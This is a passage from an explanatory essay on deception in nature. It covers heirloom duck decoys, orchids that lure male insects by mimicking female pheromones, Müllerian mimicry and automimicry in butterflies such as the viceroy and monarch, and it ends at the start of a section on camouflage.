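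If a bag can attract a heron, a carved duck beside a pond could plausibly attract ducks, though perhaps only a few. According to Smithsonian Magazine, commercial hunters needed 300 to 500 crude decoys for a hunt to imitate a whole flock.

Suppose a hunter carved a duck from a pattern that carvers had copied for generations because it attracted ducks. The hunter's granddaughter inherits the carving and puts it by her pond because she likes how it looks, and wild ducks see it and land.

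On the traditional definition, the granddaughter doesn't deceive the ducks, because she has no intentions about them. The carver did want ducks to make this mistake, and a person can deceive after death, as a forger may if people later believe the forged diary. But the carver wanted to bring ducks within range of a gun, and had no part in putting the decoy by this pond. So it seems most natural to say that the decoy misleads the ducks without anyone deceiving them.

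Griffiths calls a feature a vestige when people have gone so long without selecting it for its old effect that it would have disappeared if it hadn't acquired another use. His example is the Māori "fish-hook" pendant, which survives as decoration. Retiring one decoy doesn't change why carvers copied the pattern, so its shape still has the function of attracting ducks. By Artiga and Paternotte's definition, the decoy is deceptive even though nobody alive intends it to mislead anything. The decoy carver Lem Ward had a similar intuition. In his poem, which the Mariners' Museum reproduces, a decoy that "some fool collector" has put on a shelf wants to go back to the river.

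A duck from a garden centre could look identical to a decoy and attract the same birds. But if a factory has spent decades copying the decoy pattern for people who want ornaments, the duck exists to be decorative, and misleading wild ducks is a side effect. It is hard to say exactly when the pattern loses its old function of deceiving birds. Artiga and Paternotte favour counting only fairly recent history, but they admit there is no principled way to decide how recent.

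On Artiga's two-part account, the inherited decoy keeps its history and its carver's intention but no longer has a user's intention, so it is a less central case than a decoy in use. The garden-centre duck has neither the history nor the intention. It could gain a function without anyone touching it, because Artiga counts deliberately leaving something alone as a form of control. Artiga's example is a gardener who lets a plant grow because a neighbour is allergic to it. If the granddaughter notices that wild ducks mistake her ornament for a real one, and leaves it there so that more will come, she gives it the function of attracting them and, on the intentional view, begins to deceive them.

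## Orchids that imitate female insects

Several hundred orchid species get male insects to carry their pollen by imitating the insects' females, and hardly any of them give the insects anything in return. An orchid has no nervous system, so it can't know that there are insects to attract. Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014) note in *Sexual deception* that this way of attracting pollinators evolved independently on at least four continents.

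### From the first flower to the second

The early spider orchid, *Ophrys sphegodes*, depends on males of a solitary bee, *Andrena nigroaenea*. Orchids of this genus attract passing insects first by scent, then by sight and finally by touch, according to *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*. The male bee follows the scent to the flower and lands on its lip, a large, furry petal. He grips the lip and tries to mate with it, a behavior biologists call pseudocopulation.

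An orchid's male and female organs form a single column, which in this flower stands just above the lip. As the bee moves about, his head touches the column, and one or both of the flower's pollen packets stick to it. Then he gives up and flies away. His visit produces no seeds unless he makes the same mistake at another flower and presses a packet against its stigma, the surface that receives pollen. One success can produce many seeds, since a single orchid flower can contain between 15,000 and a million, according to *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*.

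The flower also influences which way the insect faces. On the spider orchid, *Andrena nigroaenea* males carry the pollen on their heads. *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids* reports that males of this species usually face the other way on a related orchid, *Ophrys lupercalis*, so that the tip of the abdomen touches the column. But males often shift position while trying to mate, and the researchers filmed a male of another bee species leaving *O. lupercalis* with pollen packets at both ends of its body.

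Australian hammer orchids exploit a different mating routine. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* explains that female thynnine wasps live mostly underground and come up to mate. A female perches on low vegetation and releases a pheromone, and the first male to reach her carries her to a source of nectar while they mate. The orchid's hinged lip resembles one of these flightless females. When a male tries to fly off with it, the hinge swings him against the column.

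Many males that reach a flower never try to mate with it. Phillips, van Kints and colleagues (2025), in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?*, give figures from an earlier study of a tongue orchid, *Cryptostylis ovata*, and its wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*. Researchers put four flowering stems in a patch one metre square and watched for ten minutes at a time. On average, 33% of the wasps that landed tried to mate with the first flower. About three-quarters of the visitors then left the patch. Of those that went on to a second flower, 22% tried to mate with it, and of the few that reached a third, 11% did. So only five or six of every 100 wasps that landed would try to mate with a second flower.

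The males' departure may benefit the orchid. Schiestl (2005), in *On the success of a swindle*, points out that deceptive orchids typically produce fewer fruits than orchids with nectar, but that deception can reduce self-pollination and spread pollen farther. An insect that finds nectar has a reason to try the next flower on the same plant, whereas a deceived male is more likely to carry the pollen to a different plant, if he is deceived again.

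### How biologists identified the scent

Schiestl traces the idea of pollination by deception to Christian Konrad Sprengel, who reported in 1793 that several orchids had no nectar and proposed that they trick their visitors. Charles Darwin confirmed that many orchids lacked nectar but found it "utterly incredible" that bees would go from flower to flower in the hope of finding it.

Males that visit an *Ophrys* flower try to mate with it rather than look for nectar. Two observers discovered this behaviour independently in the early twentieth century. Pouyanne described it in *Ophrys*, and the Australian naturalist Edith Coleman reported in 1927 that male wasps pollinate *Cryptostylis* by trying to mate with it. When Coleman hid some of the flowers, the wasps still found them, so she concluded that scent was involved as well as mimicry.

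A Swedish research programme began studying the scent of *Ophrys* orchids in 1948, but nobody identified the compounds that attract a pollinator until the late 1990s. This was difficult because an *Ophrys* flower can give off more than 100 compounds, most of which might have nothing to do with bees. Researchers narrowed these down by using a male pollinator's antenna as a detector. They separated an extract into its compounds and passed these one at a time over an antenna connected to electrodes. An electrical response meant that the male could smell that compound.

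Bohman, Weinstein and colleagues report in *Identification of (Z)-8-Heptadecene and n-Pentadecane* (2020) that this method revealed 14 active compounds that the early spider orchid shares with females of the bee that pollinates it. They were long-chain alkanes and alkenes, two kinds of hydrocarbon, of which only alkenes contain a double bond.

An antennal response doesn't show how a male will react to a smell. In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000) tested males' reactions in the field with dummy females. Dummies scented with extract from virgin females or from the orchid's lip drew significantly more reactions than odourless ones. In tests with synthetic compounds, alkenes made males approach and pounce more often, alkanes alone worked no better than no scent, and the two together attracted males most strongly.

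The orchid's leaves contained mostly the same compounds in different proportions. Males therefore seem to respond more to the proportions than to any rare compound, and the lip has the proportions that attract them.

For some other orchids, the evidence shows only that insects' antennae respond to the scent compounds. Bohman and colleagues found two such compounds that the fly orchid, *Ophrys insectifera*, shares with females of one of its pollinating wasps. They couldn't find males of that species, so they used the antennae of a close relative that also pollinates the orchid. The two compounds are good candidates for attracting males, but the team had too few wasps to test in the field whether the compounds draw males to a dummy.

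### Copies that differ from the female

A flower can attract males with a much simpler scent than the spider orchid's. The Australian orchid *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* attracts the wasp *Neozeleboria cryptoides* with a single compound that the female wasp also produces. Chemists named the compound chiloglottone, after the orchid. *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation* reports that *C. valida* attracts a different wasp with the same compound, while a close lookalike of *C. valida* needs a specific blend of two chiloglottones to attract its own pollinator.

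Schiestl notes that the flower of *C. trapeziformis* is significantly larger than the female it imitates and produces up to 100 times as much of the attractive compound. This may make it a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural stimulus that provokes a stronger response than the original. If males tend to follow the strongest scent, they would usually reach a nearby female, but a flower that smells stronger than any female could exploit the same habit. In that case, the flower imitates the female's compound, but producing so much of it works more like the sensory exploitation that may explain some glowing baits.

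In *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals*, Ayasse, Schiestl and colleagues (2003) found that flowers of the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, attracted male wasps more strongly than the wasps' own females did. Biologists had previously assumed that males visited *Ophrys* flowers only as a second choice and ignored them once real females were around.

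The flower of *Cryptostylis ovata* may imitate a substance that only later turns into a pheromone. Phillips and colleagues already knew that an acid from the flower made male wasps approach but not mate. They cut flowers into pieces to find the source of the rest of the attraction, and recorded 382 responses. The middle and tip of the lip attracted about twice as many males as the other parts, and some males tried to mate with these pieces. These parts contained two alkenes, one of which was also the main alkene in female wasps.

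The researchers then put different scents on red plastic models of the flower.

| Scent on the model | Three-minute trials | Approached only | Landed | Share of landing males that tried to mate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent only | 12 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Acid | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0% |
| Acid and two alkenes, various amounts | 36 | 124 | 18 | 6% |
| Acid and about three times as much of the alkenes | 18 | 45 | 33 | 27% |

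The alkenes helped, but only in surprisingly large amounts, and they hardly evaporate. Phillips and colleagues therefore proposed that the alkenes are pro-pheromones, compounds that become attractive only after something outside the insect changes them. Some sawflies, cockroaches and other insects produce alkenes that react with air to form aldehydes, smaller and more volatile compounds that attract mates. If the orchid's alkenes do the same, the flower imitates the compounds a female produces, and air turns them into the attractant. If so, the right aldehydes should work in much smaller amounts than the alkenes.

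A flower doesn't have to look like a female insect to attract males. In *Sexually deceptive orchids with distinct flower morphologies elicit different behaviours* (2025), de Jager, Reiter and colleagues studied two spider orchids in south-eastern Australia. *Caladenia cardiochila* has a small flower with an insect-like lip. *C. lowanensis* has a much larger flower, with long, spreading sepals (the outer parts of the flower) that end in swollen, dark purple clubs. The researchers moved flowers of both around a site in 326 three-minute trials and used DNA to identify the visiting wasps. Both orchids attracted males of the same wasp species.

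These wasps tried to mate with the lip of the first orchid and the sepal tips of the second, and dissections showed that these parts released the scent. Males handled the lip more often in *C. cardiochila*, which brought them closer to the column, but the two orchids had similar pollination success. Scent apparently determines which part of a flower this wasp treats as a female, and shape matters less than the insect-like lip of *C. cardiochila* would suggest.

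### What the mistake costs

A male that tries to mate with a flower usually survives, and biologists long considered the harm negligible. Lehtonen and Whitehead list several harms that researchers have since documented or inferred. Some males prefer flowers to real females, and a 1965 report described a male that stopped mating with a female to inspect a flower. Other orchids trap their pollinators, which sometimes die inside.

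The deception also harms female wasps. Wong and Schiestl's *How an orchid harms its pollinator* (2002) reports field experiments with *Chiloglottis trapeziformis* in which male wasps couldn't tell the orchid's scent from a female's, but learned to avoid areas with orchids in them. Females near orchids therefore received fewer approaches than lone females did, and no male tried to mate with them. Females also received fewer approaches in a large patch of orchids than in a small one.

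Two years later, Wong, Salzmann and Schiestl reported in *Pollinator attractiveness increases with distance from flowering orchids* that a female could reduce this disadvantage by being further from the flowers. She can't fly, so she would have to walk. Even if females walk away from orchids, that wouldn't show that the behaviour evolved because of the orchids. A patch that smells of many females might also be a poor place to look for hosts for her young, because many rivals would be looking there too.

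Tongue orchids do more direct harm to the wasps that pollinate them. Gaskett, Winnick and Herberstein (2008), in *Orchid sexual deceit provokes ejaculation*, found that the wasps often ejaculate on the flower and waste large amounts of sperm. The orchid species that provoke this behaviour also had the highest pollination success, so selection on the flowers may favour the behaviour that harms the wasps most.

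Amy Brunton Martin, Anne Gaskett and James O'Hanlon measured how much sperm male wasps lose to orchids. The University of Auckland's *Sexually deceptive orchids and a duped wasp* (2020) describes their field trials at six sites with the tongue orchid *Cryptostylis subulata*, which compared males from places with and without tongue orchids. Their paper *Orchid sexual deceit affects pollinator sperm transfer* reports that a male had about 50,000 sperm on average and ejaculated about 10% of his stock in one encounter. Males allowed to mate with a flower had significantly less sperm left than males that were not. If a male lost a tenth of his remaining sperm each time and made no more, seven flowers would use up about half his original supply.

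Males from sites with orchids ejaculated less on the flowers than males that had never encountered one. This could be an evolved defence, but Brunton Martin and colleagues give two other explanations. The males may have learned to avoid orchids, or they may use less sperm per mating when females seem plentiful. Raising males from both kinds of site without exposure to orchids would help show whether the difference is inherited or due to experience.

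### Why males still respond

Because of these losses, selection should favour males that can tell a flower from a female. But a choosier male will also reject some real females, and missing one is usually worse than wasting time on a flower. Lehtonen and Whitehead modelled this trade-off mathematically, with the orchid's scent and the male's choosiness evolving together.

In the model, females' scents vary around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Flowers' scents vary by the same amount around an average of *x*, so *x* = 0 is a perfect copy. A male tries to mate with anything whose scent is within a distance *y* of the females' average, which makes him choosier when *y* is smaller. Let *p*₁ be the chance that he accepts a real female, *p*₂ the chance that he accepts a flower, and *α* the share of his encounters that are with flowers. His reproductive success is then proportional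 to

(1 − *α*)*p*₁ / *r*,

where *r* is the average time and energy he spends on an encounter. A mating with a female costs one unit, a mating with a flower costs *r*₂, and rejecting either costs *r*₃, so

*r* = (1 − *α*)*p*₁ + *αr*₂*p*₂ + *r*₃[(1 − *α*)(1 − *p*₁) + *α*(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose half the encounters are with flowers, a flower uses as much of the male's resources as a real mating, and a rejection uses a tenth as much.

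| Flower's scent | Male | Females accepted | Flowers accepted | Real matings per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor copy (*x* = 3) | Less choosy (*y* = 2) | 95% | 16% | 0.79 |
| Poor copy (*x* = 3) | Choosier (*y* = 1) | 68% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Perfect copy (*x* = 0) | Less choosy (*y* = 2) | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Perfect copy (*x* = 0) | Choosier (*y* = 1) | 68% | 68% | 0.48 |

The choosier male does slightly better when the flower is a poor copy of a female, but worse when the copy is perfect, because he then turns away females and flowers at the same rate. In many of Lehtonen and Whitehead's simulations, males therefore became choosier at first, the flowers became better copies, and the males then accepted nearly everything. The males in the last two rows do much worse than those in the first two, but being choosy no longer helps them.

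The outcome also depends on how much producing the mimicry reduces the orchid's own fitness. If a good copy reduced it only slightly, the mimic won even when mistakes greatly reduced the receiver's fitness. If both reductions were large, mimicry could disappear. Lehtonen and Whitehead suspect that copying a scent reduces fitness little, especially when the scent consists of one compound or a few related ones, and that this helps explain why so many sexual deceivers use scent. Their model holds the females' scent fixed, but real females might evolve a new scent that flowers don't yet match, which would help males tell them apart.

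A simpler explanation is that most males rarely meet an orchid. Many of these insects also live where the orchid doesn't grow, and if few males lose anything, selection for better discrimination is weak. The high pollination success of tongue orchids doesn't fit this idea well, since it suggests that their wasps visit often. In Lehtonen and Whitehead's model, the proportion of mimics affected how choosy males became along the way, but not the final outcome. Rare encounters could still affect whether the insect population survives, which is a separate question from whether males evolve to resist.

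Males learn from being deceived. Pollinators of several orchids avoid a spot where they have just met a flower, so experimenters keep moving their flowers around. De Jager and colleagues note that thynnine wasps' visits to a spot fall off within about four minutes, but that the avoidance apparently doesn't last beyond 24 hours. These findings come from *Short-term but not long-term patch avoidance in an orchid-pollinating solitary wasp*. In the early spider orchid, Schiestl reports, males learn to avoid the scent of an individual flower. Since flowers differ in scent, a male that has learned to avoid one can still be deceived by the next.

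It is less clear that this learning evolved as a defence against orchids. In many solitary wasps a female mates only once, so a male has little reason to return to a place where he has already mated. A habit of avoiding such places would make him leave an orchid patch even if his ancestors had never encountered an orchid. The habit protects him only partly, and may even help the plant if he carries pollen away and is deceived by another orchid elsewhere.

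Gaskett and colleagues proposed another reason why the insects can withstand the deception. In bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, a system called haplodiploidy. A female that never mates because orchids have distracted the males can still have sons. Her sons add to the number of males available to pollinate orchids and mate with the next generation of females.

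Researchers have tested this idea with a population model and museum records. In the model, haplodiploid insects stayed more numerous and survived among more orchids than otherwise similar insects whose females must mate to reproduce. The model also predicted an excess of males where the orchids were common. In *Museum records indicate male bias in pollinators of sexually deceptive orchids*, Brunton Martin, Gaskett and O'Hanlon (2021) found that *Lissopimpla excelsa* populations living with tongue orchids were more male-biased than those living without them. This supports the hypothesis, but people may simply catch more males where flowers attract them, so counts of wasps reared from wild hosts would be stronger evidence.

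Nearly all known pollinators of sexually deceptive orchids are haplodiploid, as the hypothesis predicts. However, all bees and wasps are haplodiploid, so the pattern could come from another trait they share, such as males that search for females by scent. Fungus gnats and beetles, which are not haplodiploid, also pollinate some of these orchids. And haplodiploidy could explain only how a population survives being deceived. A male that wasted less sperm without missing any females should still leave more daughters than his neighbours, so the trade-off between the two kinds of error better explains why males haven't evolved to resist.

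### A sender that perceives nothing

In 1928 Coleman wrote of the orchid's "Machiavellian cunning", but this is a metaphor, since the plant has no brain. A *Photuris* female sees a male's flash before she answers it, whereas an orchid can release its scent with no insect nearby. Nothing in the plant represents a bee, a female or the mistake the bee will make. An explanation of the deception must therefore draw on the scent's evolutionary history and the insect's response to it.

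The hydrocarbons that attract males to the early spider orchid are part of the waxy surface layer that stops plants from drying out. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in the flowers of 18 out of 20 related species. When they mapped these results onto the family tree, they found that alkenes were older than sexual deception in *Ophrys*. Selection could therefore produce a bee's pheromone by changing the proportions of compounds that the flowers already contained.

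Small genetic changes can alter those proportions. Slavković and Bendahmane (2025), in *Plants, Pollinators and Pheromones*, describe *Ophrys* genes for enzymes that determine where an alkene's double bond goes. A change to a single amino acid in one of these enzymes enabled an orchid to imitate the pheromone of a different bee. One of the important genes arose as a spare copy of a gene involved in routine fatty acid production.

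Visual imitation can also start piecemeal. A South African daisy, *Gorteria diffusa*, has dark spots on its petals that male bee flies mistake for females. Slavković and Bendahmane summarise evidence that the daisy's ancestors reused three sets of genes that had other functions. Genes involved in handling iron changed the colour of the spots, a gene normally active in root hairs gave them a texture that prompts males to try to mate, and another set moved the spots to a more convincing position.

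These studies show where the scent's raw materials came from and which genes changed. It is mostly an inference that flowers with a more attractive scent left more offspring, but the inference is well supported because the lip's blend closely matches the bee's pheromone, the leaves' blend doesn't, and males respond to the match. The compounds exist in the plant because they keep water in, while the lip has them in those particular proportions because that blend attracts males.

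The male's visit to the orchid is a receiver error for the same reason as a moth's flight to a bolas spider, whether or not the orchid's scent is strictly a signal. A male can make the same error with a scented dummy. Researchers put the scent on the dummy to test his response, whereas the orchid has it because earlier males carried pollen between flowers that smelled like females.

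## Müllerian mimicry, automimicry and how far they mislead

In Müllerian mimicry, named after the naturalist Fritz Müller, defended species resemble each other. A bird that confuses two foul-tasting species may lose nothing, whereas a bird that refuses a hoverfly misses a meal, and a male wasp that tries to mate with an orchid wastes time and sperm. In automimicry, some members of a species lack its usual defence but look just like the members that have it.

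### Müller's calculation

Two Brazilian butterflies, *Ituna ilione* and *Thyridia megisto*, have almost the same pattern of transparent yellowish patches, black bands and white spots. Entomologists had always classed them as close relatives. Müller compared their wing veins and the males' scent organs, and concluded that they belonged to groups that had separated long ago. Bates's explanation of mimicry didn't apply because both groups are distasteful, and a butterfly that birds already reject seems to gain nothing by looking like another one.

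Müller, in *Ueber die Vortheile der Mimicry bei Schmetterlingen* (1878), argued that whether two distasteful species benefit from looking alike depends on how predators know what to avoid. The resemblance is useless if predators know by instinct, but if each one has to learn, it kills some butterflies first. When two species look alike, what a bird learns from one also protects the other, so together they lose only as many as each would have lost alone.

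Suppose that the predators in a district must kill *n* butterflies with a certain appearance before they learn to avoid it. Species 1 has *a*₁ members and species 2 has *a*₂. If the two look different, each loses *n*. If predators can't tell them apart, the deaths fall on both in proportion to their numbers, and species 1 loses

*n* × *a*₁/(*a*₁ + *a*₂).

Species 2 loses the rest. The table gives the result when *n* is 100.

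| | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Deaths if the species look different | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths if they look alike | 20 | 80 |
| Lives saved by the resemblance | 80 | 20 |
| Lives saved as a share of the species | 8% | 0.5% |

If one species is a quarter as numerous as the other, it gains 16 times as much per head. It saves four times as many lives, because most of the shared deaths fall on the more common species, and each life saved is four times as large a share of its population. The relative advantage is therefore the square of the ratio between the two populations. In *Ituna and Thyridia* (1879), Müller gives an example with 1,200 deaths and populations of 2,000 and 10,000, where the ratio of benefits is 25 to 1. If one species were a thousand times as common as the other, the rarer one would benefit a million times as much.

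A rare butterfly could therefore evolve to closely resemble a common one that tastes no worse. If both were about equally common, each would benefit from becoming more like the other, and Müller thought it might be pointless to ask which was the model. Frequency dependence also works in the opposite direction from that in Batesian mimicry, because each additional foul-tasting butterfly lowers the risk for all the others that share its pattern.

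The entomologist Raphael Meldola presented a translation of the 1879 paper to the Entomological Society in London, where it met objections. Jenner Weir had thrown caterpillars into an aviary day after day, and the birds ignored the inedible ones. He concluded that birds inherit their knowledge of what to avoid. In that case *n* would be close to zero and there would be no deaths to share. But the hand-reared birds in Mostler's experiments attacked wasps eagerly until they learned to avoid them, so at least some birds have to learn, and Weir's may have done so before they reached the aviary. Some caution is also inherited. Milius notes in *Rethinking Bad Taste* that newly hatched chicks hesitate to peck at anything with yellow and black stripes.

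Bates thought Müller's calculation left part of the problem unsolved. In tropical South America, he had seen half a dozen species of butterflies and moths from different genera change their colours together every few hundred miles. This is roughly what Müller's argument predicts, since a butterfly benefits only from looking like others that the same birds meet.

### When one species tastes worse

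Müller's calculation assumes that predators learn equally from every butterfly they kill. In 1993 the biologist Mike Speed published a mathematical model of a predator that learns to avoid very nasty prey after one encounter but keeps eating small amounts of milder prey. In this model, a milder lookalike could weaken the protection of a nastier species. Speed called this quasi-Batesian mimicry, because the milder species has some defence but still harms the species it resembles, as an edible mimic would.

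Speed's team tested the idea on wild birds with prey made of pastry. As Milius describes it, the researchers dyed pieces of dough, put them on triangular cards and made some taste bad with mustard and quinine. In spring 1995 they set out 85 pieces on each of two Liverpool lawns every day for 40 days, and repeated the experiment a year later. Blackbirds, sparrows, robins and starlings came to feed.

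In one period of the study, published in 2000, there were equal numbers of a very nasty prey and a half-nasty lookalike. By Müller's calculation, the very nasty prey should have suffered half as many attacks as an equally nasty kind with no lookalike, but it suffered more. However, the team couldn't control which birds visited, and new arrivals may have caused some unexpected results in certain weeks.

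At the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, Johanna Mappes and Rauno Alatalo gained more control by inventing prey that no bird could have met before. They covered the floor of a large room with paper marked with Xs and set out slices of almond in small paper envelopes. Some envelopes carried bold symbols, and the researchers could soak the almonds inside these in a bitter solution. Eira Ihalainen and colleagues found that moderately distasteful lookalikes did not seem to slow great tits' learning to avoid the most distasteful prey.

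Hannah Rowland, Speed, Ihalainen and others then used the room to measure what happened to the prey, by recording the first 50 envelopes each bird chose. In 2007 they reported that both the worst-tasting prey and its milder lookalike benefited from the resemblance, so they had not found the effect Speed predicted.

The Liverpool team kept the total number of prey constant, while the team in Finland varied it. Suppose a bird attacks 10 out of 50 foul-tasting prey. Then 50 milder lookalikes join them, and the bird attacks 16 of the 100. The milder prey have made it less cautious, but the risk to each foul-tasting individual has fallen from 20% to 16%. The foul-tasting prey would be worse off only if the bird attacked more than 20 of the 100.

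Later experiments with great tits helped to separate these effects. Rowland, Hoogesteger and colleagues (2010), in *A tale of 2 signals*, found that defended prey survived better alongside another defended kind, even when the two looked different, because the attacks were spread over more prey. Perfect mimicry brought an extra benefit because the birds learned to avoid the prey more effectively.

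Ruxton, Mappes and colleagues (2010), in *Mimicry between unequally defended prey can be parasitic*, kept the number of strongly defended prey fixed and added a moderately defended species with two forms, only one of which looked like the strongly defended prey. As the researchers raised the proportion of lookalikes, birds ate a larger share of the prey with the shared pattern. When lookalikes were rare, they gained protection without putting pressure on the strongly defended prey. The birds' choices also depended on how much toxin each had already eaten, which suggests they weighed the food value of moderately toxic prey against the toxin.

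That last result helps explain why the difference between Batesian and Müllerian mimicry is a matter of degree. In the attack rule, *b*, the bird's gain from eating a mimic, is positive for an edible hoverfly, so attacking is worthwhile once hoverflies are common enough. If eating the mimic does the bird more harm than good, *b* is negative, and attacking isn't worthwhile however common the mimic becomes. For a moderately toxic butterfly, *b* could be positive or negative, depending on how hungry the bird is. The rule describes a bird that already knows the odds, so unlike the experiments, it leaves out the mistakes a bird makes while learning.

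Kokko, Mappes and Lindström, in *Alternative prey can change model–mimic dynamics between parasitism and mutualism*, likewise conclude that there is no strict border, and that the availability of other food can determine whether a milder lookalike helps or harms its partner. The same two butterflies could be Müllerian mimics in a summer when caterpillars are plentiful and closer to a model and its Batesian mimic when they are scarce. Milius reports a more radical suggestion, that no two species are equally nasty and so there may be no equal partners in nature. On the attack rule, though, a milder species is a parasite only if it is also worth eating.

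### The viceroy butterfly

For decades, biology textbooks used the viceroy, an orange and black North American butterfly, as the standard example of Batesian mimicry. They described it as a tasty insect that birds avoid because it looks like two foul-tasting ones, the monarch and the queen.

David Ritland and Lincoln Brower tested this by removing the butterflies' wings so that birds couldn't rely on a pattern they had learned to avoid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Research Exposes Myth on Butterfly Coloring* (1991), they fed red-winged blackbirds the wingless bodies of all three butterflies and of a species the birds normally eat. They recorded whether the birds ate each body and, if not, how long they handled it.

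Ritland and Brower (1991), in *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, reported that viceroys were as unpalatable as monarchs and significantly more unpalatable than queens from Florida, and reclassified the viceroy as a Müllerian mimic of both. In a commentary on the result, the entomologist Richard Vane-Wright suggested that Batesian mimicry might be much rarer than biologists had thought, because a harmless species seems more likely to evolve a defence than to depend on bluff.

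The reclassification depended on where the viceroys came from. In *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model queen butterfly* (2019), Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues surveyed eight sites in Florida. In the south they caught about 37 queens and 16 viceroys an hour. In the north they caught 28 viceroys an hour but only about one queen every eight hours, probably because the vine that queen caterpillars eat is rare there. They saw no monarchs at any site.

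If viceroys depended on queens for protection, they should have been scarce in the north. Prudic and colleagues found that northern viceroys contained more of the bitter compounds that the species gets from willows than southern ones did. The willows were chemically similar across Florida, so the difference must have come from the butterflies. Chinese mantises needed an average of 4 trials to learn to avoid northern viceroys and 10 to learn to avoid southern ones. They then avoided northern viceroys for about 15 days and southern ones for about 6.

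Prudic and colleagues therefore describe the viceroy as a Batesian mimic where queens are common and a Müllerian mimic where they are rare. "Batesian" may slightly overstate how harmless southern viceroys are, since mantises did eventually learn to avoid them, so "quasi-Batesian" might fit better. The researchers also say that tests with vertebrate predators would be useful, and birds might rank the butterflies differently from mantises. *Trichromacy is insufficient for mate detection in a mimetic butterfly* presents *Limenitis*, the viceroy's genus, as an example of Müllerian mimicry and describes the viceroy as a co-mimic of both monarch and queen, without distinguishing between regions.

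The viceroy's closest relatives are fairly palatable and mostly lack warning colours. Prudic and colleagues infer that the viceroy began as a Batesian mimic, and that populations without queens to protect them may then have evolved stronger defences. If so, Vane-Wright was partly right about the viceroy, but its pattern would have been misleading when it first evolved. The pattern would then have become accurate in the north, without having to change, as the butterflies there became more toxic.

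This history could also help explain how warning colours begin. A conspicuous new pattern is dangerous to the first few individuals that have it, since predators notice them but haven't yet learned to leave them alone. A mimic that evolves its own toxins doesn't face this problem, because predators already avoid its pattern.

### Harmless monarchs

Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweeds and related plants, many of which contain heart poisons called cardiac glycosides. The insects store these poisons into adulthood, in amounts that depend on the plant. *Ecological Chemistry and the Palatability Spectrum* (1968) reports that monarchs raised on one plant species were six times as emetic (likely to cause vomiting) as those raised on another. Monarchs raised on a related plant without cardiac glycosides weren't emetic.

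A monarch without poison has the same wings as a poisonous one. A bird that avoids monarchs after a poisonous one made it sick also spares the harmless ones. As with flies that mimic wasps, this protection lasts only while the harmless monarchs are not too common.

A bird that avoids a harmless monarch is right about the species and wrong only about the danger, unlike one that confuses a hoverfly with a wasp. The great tits in Taylor and colleagues' experiment learned to tell even very good artificial mimics from wasps, but looking more carefully at a monarch doesn't help, because its wings don't show which plant it ate as a caterpillar. A bird would have to taste the butterfly, as some of the lizards did with ants. Because monarchs vary so much in how poisonous they are, the mistake also comes in degrees. Avoiding a weakly poisonous one may be an overreaction or, for a bird that isn't very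 hungry, the right decision.

A harmless monarch may not be a mimic at all. Artiga and Paternotte require a mimic to be only a *partial* copy, since an identical one would be another example of the model. A harmless monarch inherits the pattern that all monarchs have, rather than copying poisonous ones in that sense. The pattern presumably exists because it usually warned predators correctly, and in this respect it resembles the capuchin's mistaken alarm at the peccary. But the harmless monarch dependably benefits from the bird's error.

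Selection could still favour females that lay some of their eggs on harmless plants if caterpillars grow faster there and birds avoid the adults anyway because most monarchs are toxic. The choice of plant would then exist partly because predators mistake harmless monarchs for toxic ones, although the wing pattern would still exist because it warns predators.

### Whether confusing two species is an error

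Müllerian mimicry is the reverse of the monarch case, because the predator may mistake one species for another but is still right that the prey is dangerous. The table compares both cases with the hoverfly and a mildly defended mimic.

| Prey | Does it look like another species? | Does a bird that avoids it overestimate the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoverfly | Yes | Yes |
| Butterfly as foul-tasting as its lookalike | Yes | No |
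| Viceroy from southern Florida | Yes | Probably, to some extent |
| Monarch without poison | No | Yes |

Researchers disagree about whether Müllerian mimicry involves any deception. Font (2018), in *Mimicry, Camouflage and Perceptual Exploitation*, argues that all mimicry is deceptive because the receiver misidentifies the mimic. On this view, a bird that can't tell two foul-tasting butterflies apart makes a perceptual error, even if the error does it no harm. Font acknowledges that other biologists, including Martin Stevens and Paul Weldon, don't consider Müllerian mimicry deceptive.

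Artiga and Paternotte also think Müllerian mimicry typically doesn't deceive. A bird can't tell whether it is looking at a viceroy or a monarch. They compare this to not revealing the whole truth, which they distinguish from making the bird represent something false.

The disagreement depends partly on how the bird represents the butterflies. Someone who meets one of two identical twins may be wrong to think "that's Anna", but not to think "that's one of the twins". Similarly, a bird with one category for foul-tasting orange butterflies makes no mistake by putting both species in it. It makes the error Font describes only if it takes a viceroy for a monarch in particular. If it would avoid both anyway, researchers can't tell from its behaviour whether it has made that error, and its inability to distinguish the two species isn't enough to show that it has.

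Font has a stronger argument for species with unequal defences. A bird that avoids a mildly toxic butterfly because it looks like a very toxic one may miss a meal that would have done it more good than harm. This error matters to the bird, and researchers could detect it by checking whether hungry birds eat the milder species once its wings are removed. But because the error is about danger, it supports Font's view only for pairs with unequal defences.

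A shared pattern may even make predators more accurate. Milius describes a computer model by Angus MacDougall and Marian Stamp Dawkins in which predators sometimes misidentified prey, but less often when they had fewer kinds to tell apart. When two defended species shared a pattern, predators had one fewer kind to learn and so made fewer mistaken attacks, although they could not tell those two species apart.

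## Camouflage, masquerade and the difference between hiding and misleading

A bird that can't tell two butterflies apart still sees a butterfly, but it may never notice a moth resting on bark of the moth's own colour. It is therefore less clear that the moth deceives the bird at all. A stick insect, which people also call camouflaged, can survive in plain view if the bird takes it for a twig.

### What camouflage does to the viewer

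Rubin and Kawahara (2023) explain in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* that an animal must group the sights and sounds around it into separate objects before it can act on them. Some camouflage stops a predator from picking out the prey as an object. Other kinds work after the predator has picked it out, by misleading the predator about what the object is.

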